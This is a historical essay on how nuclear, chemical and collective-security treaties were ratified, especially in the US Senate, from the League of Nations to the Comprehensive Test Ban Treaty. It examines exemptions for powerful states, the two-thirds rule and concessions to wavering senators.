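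The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made the exemption explicit. It recognises the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they exploded a device before 1967. All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must conclude safeguards agreements with the IAEA, alone or together with other states. The preamble of an agreement for Euratom members, reprinted by Law Insider, recites this duty to conclude safeguards agreements. The nuclear-weapon states promise only to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, and the treaty sets no deadline for this and provides no inspectors to check it.

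West Germany and Japan complained that inspectors would burden their nuclear industries and might leak their commercial secrets, while their American competitors would face neither problem. In December 1967 President Johnson responded by offering to let the IAEA inspect American nuclear facilities, except those with direct significance for national security. The United States draws up the list of eligible facilities and can remove any of them, and the agency chooses which to inspect. The offer did not restrict the American weapons programme. Its purpose was to make ratification easier in countries whose nuclear activities the treaty limited.

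The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 delayed the vote in Washington, but in March 1969 the Senate approved the treaty by 83 to 15, 17 votes more than needed. Much of the opposition was about commitments that the text did not contain. Senator Sam Ervin, for instance, wanted a statement that the treaty did not oblige the United States to defend a country threatened with nuclear attack, but the Senate voted the statement down.

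### What an exemption buys

| Scheme | Who would be inspected | Who was exempt | Body in charge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Every state | Nobody in the end, but the United States would keep its bombs until the last stage | Atomic Development Authority | No agreement |
| EDC, 1952 | Firms and plants in all six members | Nobody, though rules were stricter for Germany | Commissariat | France refused |
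| Paris Agreements, 1954 | West Germany for forbidden weapons, others for permitted stocks | France and Britain from the ban | WEU Council and its agency | Approved |
| Euratom, 1957 | Civilian plants in all six members | Material in military use, in practice French | Euratom Commission | Approved |
| IAEA Statute, 1957 | States receiving its help or asking for inspection | Everyone else | Board of Governors | Approved |
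| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | States without nuclear weapons | Five nuclear-weapon states | IAEA, under separate agreements | Approved |

The first two rows differ sharply from the last four, but the six cases are not independent tests. The Baruch Plan failed in negotiations between governments, and the EDC would probably have struggled in France even without an atomic clause. The Euratom negotiators wrote the exemption partly because they knew how the EDC had ended.

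The two Senate votes may be the weakest support for the claim, although their margins were the largest. Downs and colleagues would call both treaties shallow for the United States. Senators were voting on whether other countries should accept inspection, so their votes are weak evidence of how they would treat a treaty that limited American weapons. The Senate has also approved some treaties that did limit them, so an exemption helps ratification but is not strictly necessary.

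Even an exemption does not always persuade a state to join. France and China could have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as recognised nuclear powers, but they stayed out until 1992. India called the treaty discriminatory, refused to join, and later built a bomb.

Exempting the powerful also shifts the problem of ratification to the states that are bound. West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 but ratified it only in 1975, after a debate in which Franz Josef Strauss, a former defence minister, compared the treaty to Versailles. Japan signed in 1970 and ratified in 1976. Both had the industry to build a bomb, so the treaty restricted them much more than it did the United States. They accepted it with American protection and assurances about their civilian industries, and West Germany had already renounced the manufacture of nuclear weapons in 1954. A state without similar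 protection and assurances would have less reason to agree.

Even so, control that exempts some states can achieve a good deal. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. Sweden and Switzerland both seriously considered building a bomb, then gave up the idea and joined the treaty. Inspections let a government show its neighbours that its reactors are civilian, which gives them less reason to start weapons programmes of their own. A treaty with no exemptions might have done more, but the Soviet Union refused one in 1946, and for the next two decades the practical alternative was no general treaty.

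It is unclear how much credit the treaty deserves. American alliances gave Germany and Japan less need for a bomb, and American pressure stopped programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. Safeguards also missed Iraq's secret programme before the 1991 war, because inspectors then looked mainly at material that states had declared. The treaty probably still contributed something, since it is easier to organise pressure on a country that has broken a promise.

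The bargain also depended on its timing. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. That common interest covered newcomers' weapons, and the combined American and Soviet stockpile kept growing until the mid-1980s, although both countries had ratified the treaty. Exempting the leading states is a reasonable concession when the main danger comes from more states acquiring a technology. If the main danger comes from what the leading states are building themselves, exempting them leaves most of it uncontrolled.

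## How large a majority is needed: the League of Nations and the United Nations in the US Senate

The Treaty of Versailles, which contained the founding text of the League of Nations, would have placed heavier obligations on the United States than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which mainly restricted other countries. On 19 March 1920 senators voted for it by 49 to 35, but it failed because the Constitution requires a two-thirds majority. Under the same rule, the Senate approved the United Nations Charter in 1945 by 89 to 2 and the North Atlantic Treaty in 1949 by 82 to 13. As written, neither was a lighter commitment than the League, so the two-thirds rule alone cannot explain the 1920 defeat.

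### Two-thirds of the senators present

The Constitution requires a treaty to win two thirds of the "Senators present", so the number of votes needed depends on attendance. In March 1920, 84 senators voted on the Treaty of Versailles, which needed 56 votes and fell seven short. The other twelve had formed "pairs", in which senators on opposite sides agree not to vote so that their absence doesn't affect the result. Because one no offsets two yeses under a two-thirds rule, each opponent paired with two supporters. If all twelve had voted, the count would have been 57 to 39, still seven short of the required 64.

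Low attendance can make the threshold almost meaningless. In January 1952 only six senators were in the chamber when the Senate approved the admission of Greece and Turkey to NATO, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of the North Atlantic Treaty and Subsequent Accessions*. Four votes, two-thirds of those present, would have been enough. One senator complained two days later, and the Senate voted again by roll call, 73 to 2.

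With every senator voting, 33 of 96 could block a treaty in 1920, and 34 of 100 can today. The 17 least populous states elect 34 senators and had about 7 per cent of the population at the 2020 census, though they are too divided politically to vote as a bloc.

The two-thirds rule mainly forces a President to win votes from the opposition party. The Republicans held 49 seats in 1919. Woodrow Wilson, a Democrat, would have needed 17 of them even if all 47 Democrats supported him. Under a simple majority rule, he would have needed at most two.

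### Article 10 and Lodge's reservations

Wilson negotiated the treaty in Paris himself and took no senators with him, which offended the Senate, according to Annenberg Classroom's *Senate Rejects Treaty of Versailles*. In early March 1919 Henry Cabot Lodge, a Massachusetts Republican who would soon chair the Foreign Relations Committee, presented a protest against the draft League Covenant. It carried the names of 39 Republican senators and senators-elect, six more than needed to block a treaty. Wilson therefore had a fairly exact warning of the opposition almost four months before he signed the treaty.

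Wilson did respond to senators' objections. The revised Covenant protected the Monroe Doctrine (the American policy of keeping European powers out of the Americas), left domestic questions to each state, and let members withdraw. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaty of Peace with Germany* (1919) records that Wilson told the committee in August that his partners in Paris had accepted every American suggestion. Lodge was not impressed by how Wilson dealt with senators, and wrote in a memoir quoted in the U.S. Senate's *The Senate and the League of Nations* that Wilson answered questions for two hours at a dinner and "told us nothing".

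Most of the argument was about Article 10, in which League members promised to "respect and preserve" one another's territory and independence against outside aggression. If a member was attacked, the League's Council would advise on how to meet the obligation. Lodge and others thought the article would commit the United States to defend any member.

Wilson told the committee that the Council could only advise, and only by a unanimous vote. Unless the United States was a party to the dispute, the Council could not give advice without an American vote in favour, and Congress could still reject that advice. He called the obligation under Article 10 "a moral, not a legal, obligation", but he also called the article the backbone of the Covenant. When senators pressed him, according to the newspaper report *President Throws Light on Treaty*, he said that an "absolutely compelling moral obligation"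 might be even stronger than a legal promise. That can't have reassured senators who wanted Congress to be free to refuse a war.

Lodge answered with a resolution approving the treaty with fourteen reservations, which *The Senate and the League of Nations* (Lodge, 1919) reprints with part of the debate. The second denied any obligation under Article 10 to protect another country, or to use American forces, unless Congress agreed in the particular case. Under the tenth, if the United States ever accepted a League plan to limit its armaments, it could exceed the limits without the Council's consent when at war or threatened with invasion. Under the fourteenth, the United States would not be bound by any decision in which a member and its dominions had together cast more than one vote, a rule obviously meant for the British Empire.

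Wilson would accept senators' interpretations only if they stayed outside the formal act of ratification. If they were part of it, he said, every other government would have to agree to them, including the German assembly at Weimar, and other countries would add reservations of their own. Lodge's resolution required only that three of the four main allies (Britain, France, Italy and Japan) accept the reservations in writing before it took effect. The Senate had added this condition by 48 votes to 40, according to Voteview's *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 70*. That majority was large enough to change a treaty's terms, though far too small to approve a treaty.

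The senators fell roughly into three groups. Most Democrats supported the treaty as Wilson had signed it. The "reservationists", mainly Republicans, were willing to join the League on conditions, which ranged from mild clarifications to Lodge's list. The "irreconcilables", about fifteen Republicans and a few Democrats, opposed the League in any form.

William Borah of Idaho, one of the irreconcilables, argued that Lodge's reservations would not help. Once an American representative had joined a Council decision, Congress would keep only "the bare technical right to refuse" and would never dare use it. He thought the unanimity rule was no protection either. Prussia, Austria and Russia had been unanimous in partitioning Poland, he said, and in Paris Wilson himself had agreed to let Japan take over German rights in the Chinese province of Shantung. Borah's concern about the pressure on a lone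 dissenter was reasonable, but it would count against almost any alliance.

### The votes of November and March

On 18 November 1919 Wilson wrote to Gilbert Hitchcock, the Democratic leader in the Senate, that Lodge's resolution meant the "nullification" of the treaty and that the treaty's supporters should vote against the resolution. Lodge had the letter read to the Senate the next day.

*The Treaty of Peace with Germany in the United States Senate* (Finch, 1920) reports that in November 1919 the treaty lost by 39 to 55 with reservations and by 38 to 53 without them. Very few senators voted for both versions, so more than 70 of the 96 voted that day to join the League on some terms. Putnam's example of a divided electorate includes a middle group that would accept either of two deals, but almost no senators took that position.

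Talks between the parties failed in January. In March the Senate debated the treaty again and added a fifteenth reservation, which endorsed Irish self-determination and had little to do with the League. The revised reservation on Article 10 passed 56 to 26 (Voteview, *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 237*). Wilson wrote again to oppose anything stronger than an interpretation. This time many Democrats ignored him, and the version with reservations got 49 votes.

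| Vote on 19 March 1920 | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 28 | 12 |
| Democrats | 21 | 23 |
| Total | 49 | 35 |

In the March vote, 70 per cent of the Republicans who voted supported the treaty, enough to meet the two-thirds rule if only Republicans had voted. Most of the Democrats who voted opposed it. The vote therefore doesn't fit the common summary that the Republicans blocked the treaty. van der Merwe and Hadshar repeat that summary in a research note on what the making of the UN Charter might suggest for AI agreements, which they describe as rough and based on about 20 hours of work.

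Wilson's refusal to compromise is the best single explanation of the treaty's defeat. Blocking the treaty took 29 votes, 17 more than the twelve Republican opponents had. Another 23 votes against it came from Democrats. A few of them, such as James Reed of Missouri, opposed the League on principle, but most would have approved the treaty without the reservations. It would have passed if seven of the 23 had changed sides. Even Borah had told the Senate in November that the Democrats would probably end up accepting the League with the reservations "in substance as now written".

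The rule still mattered, because under a simple majority the March resolution would have passed by 14 votes. Even then, the United States might not have joined the League. Both versions had failed to win even a simple majority in November, and Wilson could have refused to ratify the treaty. Joseph Robinson, a Democrat from Arkansas, had warned in the November debate that Wilson would probably not ask the allies to accept Lodge's terms.

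A better defence of Wilson is that a simple majority could add conditions, so if the Democrats had accepted one set of reservations, Lodge might have proposed another. Robinson accused the treaty's enemies of using reservations to do indirectly "what could not be done openly and frankly". Irreconcilables could vote for every reservation and then against the treaty. Robinson's prediction that the allies would reject the terms is doubtful. Viscount Grey, who had just returned from serving as a British envoy in Washington, argued in a letter to The Times in January 1920 that American membership with reservations was better than none.

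Article 10 was the reason for the fight over reservations. More than two-thirds of those voting in March wanted a reservation making it subject to Congress's consent. The reservation changed little in law, since Wilson had said that Congress would be free to decide anyway. But it removed the moral commitment, which was the part Wilson valued most and senators worried about most. Wilson had suffered a severe stroke in October 1919, and it is hard to know whether a healthier President would have bargained.

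Rejection also looked fairly harmless. Wilson had tried in August to make it sound damaging, telling the committee that zinc mines were running at about half capacity and that competitors could take over the markets of central Europe. But right after the March vote, Senator Philander Knox tried to bring up a resolution declaring the war with Germany over, which offered senators a way to have peace without the League.

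### The United Nations Charter

Franklin Roosevelt and his successor Harry Truman knew how Wilson had lost, and they involved Congress long before there was a treaty to approve. In September 1943 the House of Representatives passed the Fulbright Resolution, which favoured "appropriate international machinery" to keep the peace. The Senate followed in November with the Connally Resolution, named after Tom Connally of Texas, who chaired its Foreign Relations Committee. *Declaratory of War and Peace Aims of the United States* (Connally, 1943) contains the version he presented in October, under which the United States would act "through its constitutional processes" and join with "free and sovereign nations". Before passing the resolution, the Senate added that any resulting treaty would need its two-thirds vote.

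The administration also courted individual Republicans. According to the press report *World Security Organisation*, Secretary of State Cordell Hull called in two Republican senators, Joseph Ball and Harold Burton, in September 1944, and they then spoke for the American plan in the Senate. Connally and the Republican Arthur Vandenberg were delegates at the San Francisco conference of 1945, and John Foster Dulles, a Republican and future Secretary of State, advised the delegation. Origins' *The Signing of the United Nations Charter* recounts that Vandenberg and Dulles were especially active on Latin America because they believed the Senate would insist on keeping traditional American influence there. A possible opponent could thus address the subject while the text was still being negotiated, whereas Lodge had addressed it in a reservation after negotiations had ended.

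The State Department meanwhile ran its first big publicity campaign. It showed a film about the draft proposals the great powers had agreed at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington in 1944, and sent out more than 1.25 million copies of a pamphlet containing them. Van der Merwe and Hadshar report that the share of Americans who had heard of Dumbarton Oaks rose from 43 per cent in December 1944 to 60 per cent in March 1945. Support for the San Francisco conference rose from 60 per cent in January to 80 per cent after the Yalta summit in February. They credit the campaign, but the war in Europe was ending and the summit was front-page news, so the campaign's effect can't be isolated from the polls.

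Many people also credit the Senate's approval of the UN Charter to the veto held by the Security Council's five permanent members. *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (2024) quotes the jurist Richard Goldstone, who saw "no question" that the great powers would have stayed out without it, but the paper challenges the view that the vetoes were inevitable. An American draft already included a veto in December 1943, so it was not a late concession to the Senate. The Soviet Union also insisted on a strong version at San Francisco.

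The League had given every Council member a similar veto. At San Francisco the great powers compared the two voting systems in a joint statement, and the American delegation's minutes, published by the U.S. State Department, record work on its wording. The main difference was that non-permanent members would no longer have individual vetoes. For the United States, the new veto was slightly stronger than the old one because a permanent member could use it against enforcement measures even when it was a party to the dispute. The United States also needed a stronger veto because the Security Council could issue binding orders, while the League's Council could only give advice about Article 10.

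The old worry about Congress and American troops came up again in July 1945. The Charter expected members to sign agreements making forces available to the Security Council, and some senators wanted each agreement to need a two-thirds vote, according to the Nelson Evening Mail's *Charter Ratified* (1945). Truman sent a message from Potsdam promising to submit the agreements to Congress for approval "by appropriate legislation", which meant a simple majority in both houses. The Congressional Record (1945) prints the message at the start of the 28 July sitting, the day of the vote. The promise postponed the hardest question, the commitment of troops, and no country has ever concluded such an agreement.

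The UN Charter passed with 28 more votes than it needed. Southland Times' *Charter Ratified by U.S. Senate* (1945) reports that 53 Democrats, 35 Republicans and one Progressive voted in favour, and two Republicans voted against. Truman needed eight votes from outside his party, while Wilson had needed 17.

### The North Atlantic Treaty

By 1948 the Republicans controlled the Senate and Vandenberg chaired the Foreign Relations Committee. The State Department asked him to draft a resolution supporting American association with a European defence pact. His text again included the words "by constitutional process", which, the Council on Foreign Relations explains, signalled to senators that they, not the President, would have the last word. The Senate passed the resolution by 64 to 6 in June 1948, ten months before the treaty was signed.

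European governments wanted an explicit promise of American military help, but senators secured a vaguer one. Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, an attack on one member counts as an attack on all, but each member takes "such action as it deems necessary", which may or may not include armed force. Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the United States would not automatically be at war if an ally was attacked. The Congressional Research Service writes that the negotiators had weakened Article 5 to satisfy the Senate, and that some European governments wanted American weapons partly because of this.

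The committee approved the treaty by 13 votes to none. Its members had helped write Article 5 and accepted Acheson's account of it. The leading sceptics at the hearings were Forrest Donnell and Arthur Watkins, two Republicans from outside the committee who had taken no part in the drafting. This looks like a small test of whether consulting senators during drafting wins their support, though a biased one, since Donnell and Watkins asked to join the hearings because they already had doubts.

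On the Senate floor, Watkins proposed a reservation stating that the United States had no obligation to help an ally unless Congress authorised it by joint resolution. This was close to what Lodge had wanted for Article 10. The Senate had adopted its Article 10 reservation by 56 to 26 in 1920, but it rejected Watkins's by 84 to 11 in 1949. The 1949 treaty already contained much of what Lodge had asked for, so a supporter could vote against the reservation without giving up Congress's freedom to decide.

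Robert Taft, the best-known Republican opponent, objected that the treaty obliged the United States to arm Western Europe at its own expense. A reservation denying that obligation lost by 21 to 74, the closest of the three reservation votes. The administration had kept its military aid bill separate, so senators could support the alliance and decide on the money later.

The commitment grew after the vote. When a senator had asked whether the United States would have to send substantial numbers of troops to Europe more or less permanently, Acheson had answered with "a clear and absolute 'No.'" Less than 18 months later, after the invasion of South Korea, Truman decided to send them. In April 1951 the Senate voted 69 to 21 for a resolution that supported him but warned against sending more without its approval. Neither the deployment nor the resolution went through the two-thirds procedure.

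### Consultation and the veto

| | League, March 1920 | UN Charter, 1945 | North Atlantic Treaty, 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | 49–35 | 89–2 | 82–13 |
| Votes needed | 56 | 61 | 64 |
| Could other states outvote the United States? | No, except when it was a party to the dispute | No, on enforcement | No |
| Who would decide on using American forces? | Congress, according to Wilson | Congress, through later agreements | Each member for itself |
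| Opposition senators in the negotiation | None | Vandenberg | Vandenberg and others on the committee |
| Congress's war powers | Reservation adopted | Promise from Truman | Reservation rejected |

None of the three treaties was supranational for the United States in the way that the EDC was for France. The American government could block or ignore almost any decision about war. Wilson's treaty gave the United States a veto and the Senate still rejected it, so a veto is not enough to get a treaty through the Senate.

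The presidents differed much more in how they treated the opposition. Roosevelt and Truman let Republicans shape the texts before signature. Wilson made changes to satisfy Republicans but left them out of the negotiations, and later rejected their conditions. In both 1945 and 1949, the administration won far more Republican votes than it needed to reach two-thirds.

But Pearl Harbor had also discredited isolationism, and the Soviets were blockading Berlin while diplomats drafted the North Atlantic Treaty. Many Republicans would probably have supported both treaties even if the State Department had paid them much less attention. The war and the Soviet threat may explain the size of the majorities better than anything done for Vandenberg. Consultation better explains the absence of reservations, since senators had less reason to add conditions that were already in the text.

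These cases also don't show that consultation could replace a veto. The Senate has never voted on a security treaty that the opposition helped to write and that let other states send Americans to war over the US government's objection. In 1945, leaving out the veto would have defeated the Charter only if it had turned 29 supporters against it. Some of the senators most closely involved thought it would. When smaller countries attacked the veto at San Francisco, Connally tore up a copy of the draft in front of them and told them that removing the veto would do the same to the Charter.

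## What wavering votes cost: chemical and nuclear arms treaties in the US Senate

William Borah, who had argued that no reservation could make the League of Nations safe, was chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee by 1926. That December he had the Geneva Protocol, a ban on poison gas, sent back to his committee because it was heading for defeat on the Senate floor. The protocol involved no council, inspectors or troop commitments, so the main objections to the League hardly applied to it. It faced defeat because people who worked with gas had run a well-organised campaign against it.

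Later arms treaties met similar campaigns, and presidents learned to bargain for the votes they lacked by offering money for weapons or accepting a weaker treaty.

### The Geneva Protocol

A League of Nations conference on the arms trade drew up the protocol in the spring of 1925. It banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war but let states keep making and storing them.

Brigadier General Amos Fries, chief of the US Army's Chemical Warfare Service, led the opposition. *U.S. Ratification Failure* lists the chemical industry, veterans' groups and the American Chemical Society among his allies, and calls the veterans the most surprising, since many of them had been gassed. Opponents argued that gas was comparatively humane. According to EBSCO, they often cited a statistic that 25 per cent of soldiers hit by artillery shells had died, compared with 3 per cent of gas casualties.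 The comparison left out civilians, who would mostly have had no masks. In August 1925 over a thousand chemists meeting in Los Angeles declared the ban a menace to humanity and to American safety.

The protocol would not have closed any factories. But Fries's service had become a permanent part of the army only in 1920, and a promise never to use gas would have made its budget harder to defend. None of the protocol's supporters had as much at stake. One member of the American Legion, the largest veterans' organisation, said he could get 90 per cent of any local post to vote for the protocol, but the Legion was officially lobbying against it.

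The Senate debated the protocol for one day before its supporters gave up. Four years earlier, it had approved another treaty banning gas, negotiated at the Washington Naval Conference, with no votes against. That treaty never took effect because France did not ratify it. The American delegation in Washington had included senators, which may explain the difference in the Senate's response, though Fries and his allies also campaigned much harder in 1926.

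Truman withdrew the protocol after the Second World War along with other dormant treaties. Richard Nixon sent it back to the Senate in 1970, but this time the committee held it up because members wanted a stricter ban. His administration claimed that the protocol did not cover tear gas and herbicides, which American forces were using in Vietnam. Gerald Ford settled the dispute by promising to give up the first use of both in war, with some exceptions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Geneva Protocol* (1925), a copy of the text with its American history, dates the Senate's approval to 16 December 1974 and Ford's ratification to 22 January 1975.

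The half-century delay probably did little harm. Franklin Roosevelt had promised during the war that the United States would not use gas unless its enemies used it first, and many of the countries that ratified had kept the same right to retaliate.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 banned the production and possession of chemical weapons as well as their use. Many of the relevant chemicals have civilian uses, so the treaty also needed inspectors. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects plants that states have declared. Any member can also request a challenge inspection, at short notice, of any site in another member's territory. The inspected state has no right to refuse, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection. This is a supranational power, and the United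 States itself had proposed challenge inspections in 1984.

The United States had already decided to give up its chemical weapons. Tucker notes in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* that Congress ordered the destruction of most of the stockpile in 1985, and that President George H. W. Bush promised in 1991 to renounce even retaliation with gas once a convention took effect. The main change the treaty required of the United States was therefore to let foreign inspectors into American plants.

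This time the chemical industry supported ratification. Its main trade association had helped negotiators develop inspection rules that companies could accept. The convention also restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that stay outside it, so American exporters would lose business if the Senate rejected it. Industry does not always change its position like this. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), the United States later rejected a proposal for verifying the ban on biological weapons because of concerns about proprietary information.

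The treaty still faced plenty of opposition. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* argued that it would probably be unenforceable, partly because it left enforcement to the United Nations. Campaigners for the treaty often felt "out-gunned and outspent", as the Stimson Center put it, because foundations had little money for work on chemical weapons.

In 1996 the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Senate Executive Report 104-33* recommended approving the Chemical Weapons Convention with 7 conditions and 11 declarations. The administration postponed a vote that September, after the Republican presidential candidate, Bob Dole, opposed the treaty. After months of bargaining, there were 33 proposed conditions by April 1997, and negotiators supported 28 of them, according to a speech in the Congressional Record. The other five were "killer" conditions that would have prevented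 ratification, including one that would have made the United States wait for Russia to ratify. The Senate removed all five and approved the treaty on 24 April by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed, according to the Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification*.

A deadline also helped the supporters. Enough other countries had ratified the convention for it to take effect on 29 April, with or without the United States. If the Senate voted no, American companies would be subject to the trade restrictions and the American government would have no say in how the OPCW started work.

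### What the 28 conditions gave away

Clinton (1997), in *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*, wrote that the conditions covered "virtually every issue of interest and concern". The published text (U.S. Senate, 1997) is consistent with his description, and most of the conditions are harmless to the treaty. The President must brief two committees at least four times a year because the intelligence agencies had little confidence that they could monitor compliance. He must send any amendment back to the Senate. American payments to the OPCW may not normally exceed $25 million a year, adjusted for inflation, plus some verification costs.

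Other conditions protected the interests of particular constituencies. The Secretary of Defense had to ensure that American forces could fight in a contaminated environment, and the Army Chemical School had to remain under a general officer. The school trains the branch that grew out of Fries's old service, which had found a secure role in defending against gas. To protect companies, the Senate required the United States to withhold half its contribution to the OPCW if an OPCW employee leaked an American trade secret and the organization neither lifted the employee's immunity nor settled the matter.

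Two conditions affected inspections directly. The first requires the government to get a warrant if the owner of a site refuses entry, and for a challenge inspection this must be a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. That could slow an inspection, or block it when the evidence is thin, but the convention allows for constitutional limits on searches. The second condition, which is harder to defend, bars sending any sample collected in the United States to a laboratory abroad. The OPCW relies on laboratories in different countries so that nobody has to take one government's word for a result. Keeping samples in the country weakens that assurance, even if the American laboratories are excellent.

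Congress then had to pass a law to carry out the convention, which gave opponents another chance. The *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* lets companies sue the American government over secrets lost to inspectors. Once a company has made a plausible case, the government has to disprove it. An inspector whose leak costs the government money in court faces at least ten years of sanctions. During that time, American banks may not lend to him and his private aircraft may not land in the United States.

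More seriously, the law lets the President refuse any inspection he thinks may threaten national security. The clause is still in force, in Title 22 of the U.S. Code. None of the 28 conditions had given him this power. The convention lets other states send inspectors over a government's objection, but the law in effect gives the American government a veto.

An implementing law needs only a simple majority in each house, so the two-thirds rule did not protect the treaty's supporters here. The Congressional Research Service (2002) reports that the Judiciary Committee had added the refusal clause and the ban on sending samples abroad. Supporters voted for the bill anyway, hoping to change these sections when the House and Senate met to settle the final text. That meeting never took place, because Congress put the bill unamended into a huge spending act in October 1998.

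The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003) later warned that other countries might use these provisions as an excuse to adopt similar ones. Issues in Science and Technology's *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* predicted that other countries would refuse American challenge inspections and obstruct the analysis of samples. The prediction about challenge inspections is untested, since no state requested one in the convention's first 25 years. This could mean that the possibility of an inspection is enough to deter cheating, or that governments don't expect inspections to work.

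The main obligation, to destroy existing stockpiles, held up better. The United States destroyed the last of its declared stockpile under OPCW verification in 2023, sixteen years after the original deadline. Russia, which declared a larger stockpile, had finished in 2017, although its later use of nerve agents against individuals suggests that it kept some capability. The American conditions on money and oversight did not prevent the destruction of either stockpile, but the sampling and refusal clauses make it harder to search for undeclared weapons.

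### Why doves pay more

Clinton was a Democrat, and Democrats may have to concede more than Republicans do to get arms treaties ratified. In *The Ratification Premium* (2018), Kreps, Saunders and Schultz try to explain the old saying that only Nixon, a hard-line anti-communist, could go to China. They argue that a more dovish President could have gone too, but that "his ticket would have been more expensive".

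Their argument starts from a formal model in which each politician gets a payoff from military spending:

$$U = (1 - m) + g \cdot \frac{m}{m + f}$$

Here *m* is the share of the country's resources that goes to the military and *f* is the adversary's share. The first term is what remains to spend at home, and the second is the benefit of being strong relative to the adversary. Hawks care more about relative strength, so they have a higher *g*.

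As an invented example, suppose both countries spend 0.25 and a treaty would cut both to 0.16. The adversary might honour the treaty or keep spending 0.25.

| Payoff to | No treaty | Both countries cut | Only the United States cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dovish President (*g* = 0.64) | 1.07 | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| Wavering senator (*g* = 1) | 1.25 | 1.34 | 1.23 |
| Hawkish President (*g* = 1.44) | 1.47 | 1.56 | 1.40 |

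A wavering senator wants the treaty only if the adversary will keep it. He cannot judge this himself, but the President knows more. A hawkish President would lose from a treaty that the adversary broke, so the senator can take the President's signature as a sign that the treaty is safe. The senator learns nothing from a dovish President's signature, because a President who wants to spend less on arms anyway would gain even if the adversary broke the treaty.

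The dove therefore needs one of Milner's endorsers, in this case a senator who would support only a safe treaty. Such specialists tend to be more hawkish than their colleagues and may dislike even safe cuts, so they can ask for something in return for their support. Their endorsement can still help other senators judge whether the treaty is safe, provided those senators can see the concession, because a specialist would demand more to support an unsafe treaty than a safe one. Kreps and colleagues expect the concession to be extra military spending in areas the treaty doesn't cover. A concession unrelated to defence, like the public works that Carter's staff offered over the Panama Canal, would look unseemly and make it harder to argue that the package was safe.

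They then compared two pairs of nuclear treaties with Moscow, each with one treaty under a Republican President and one under a Democrat. In 1972 Nixon's military chiefs made a late demand for new weapons in return for supporting SALT I, the first strategic arms agreements. He agreed to invest in the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber, but his adviser Henry Kissinger later wrote that the administration was "determined to do" this anyway. The Senate approved the treaty on missile defences by 88 to 2.

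Carter satisfied his military chiefs over SALT II in 1979, then faced further demands from Sam Nunn, a Democratic senator respected on defence. Carter had asked for a 3 per cent increase in the defence budget after inflation. Nunn and two colleagues wanted at least 4 to 5 per cent, and in December Carter announced about 4. Nunn still wasn't satisfied, but he was reportedly leaning towards approval when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. After the invasion, no concession Carter could offer would have won the treaty's approval.

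The second pair of treaties is more striking. George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty of 2002 had no inspection system of its own and relied on one from an earlier treaty. Senator John Kerry called it as "flimsy" a treaty as the Senate had ever considered, but the Senate approved it unanimously. Barack Obama's New START of 2010 included a new inspection system, yet he had to make major concessions to get it through. Senators' doubts about verification evidently depend on which president is asking for their trust as well as on what inspectors may do.

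Two pairs of treaties are limited evidence, and the second pair is not closely matched. Between the two votes, Russia invaded Georgia and the parties moved further apart. The inspection system that Bush had relied on also expired in December 2009, so Obama had to negotiate a replacement, which senators could scrutinize. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that the model cannot separate a senator's honest fear of Russia from a wish to deny a President of the other party a victory. Nunn also fits their theory imperfectly, because a hawkish endorser should stand to the right of the senator whose vote would have decided the matter, and on their own measure of ideology he stood slightly to the left.

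Their list of arms treaties includes the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, but they do not use it as a case study. The treaty is the obvious further test because a dovish President signed it and the Senate voted it down.

### The test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size. The United States had not carried out one since 1992, so ratifying the treaty would have made an existing policy permanent without changing much in the short run. Clinton sent it to the Senate in 1997, but Jesse Helms, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, did not hold a hearing on it for two years.

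Democrats threatened to hold up other business if they did not get a vote on the treaty. At the end of September 1999 the Republican leader, Trent Lott, suddenly offered to hold one within two weeks, and they accepted, having miscounted their support. Jon Kyl of Arizona and a few colleagues had spent months quietly lining up more than the 34 opponents needed to block the treaty.

Clinton had tried to secure support for the treaty in advance by promising the weapons laboratories a programme, costing about $4.5 billion a year, to keep old warheads reliable through experiments and computer simulation. When the three laboratory directors testified on 7 October, they said that the programme would probably work but that they could not guarantee it. Their answer was scientifically fair, but it was a weak endorsement that gave an excuse to any wavering senator who wanted to vote no.

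Monitoring caused a similar problem. The treaty's network of seismic and other stations was designed to detect explosions of about one kiloton (equal to a thousand tons of TNT), and could detect smaller ones in many places. Early in October the press reported that the CIA could not reliably tell whether Russia was conducting very small tests. Since the treaty banned every explosion, opponents could call any detection limit a loophole. Supporters replied that tests too small to detect would be of little use for developing new weapons. The underlying disagreement was about how much an undetected test would matter, which better seismometers alone could not settle.

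As defeat approached, Clinton and 62 senators asked for the vote to be postponed, the senators in a signed letter. But changing the schedule required unanimous consent, and a handful of opponents refused. On 13 October the treaty got 48 votes to 51, 18 short of two-thirds. Every Democrat who voted yes or no supported it, but only 7 per cent of the Republicans did. Bower (2008) writes that people considered the vote the worst foreign policy defeat of Clinton's presidency.

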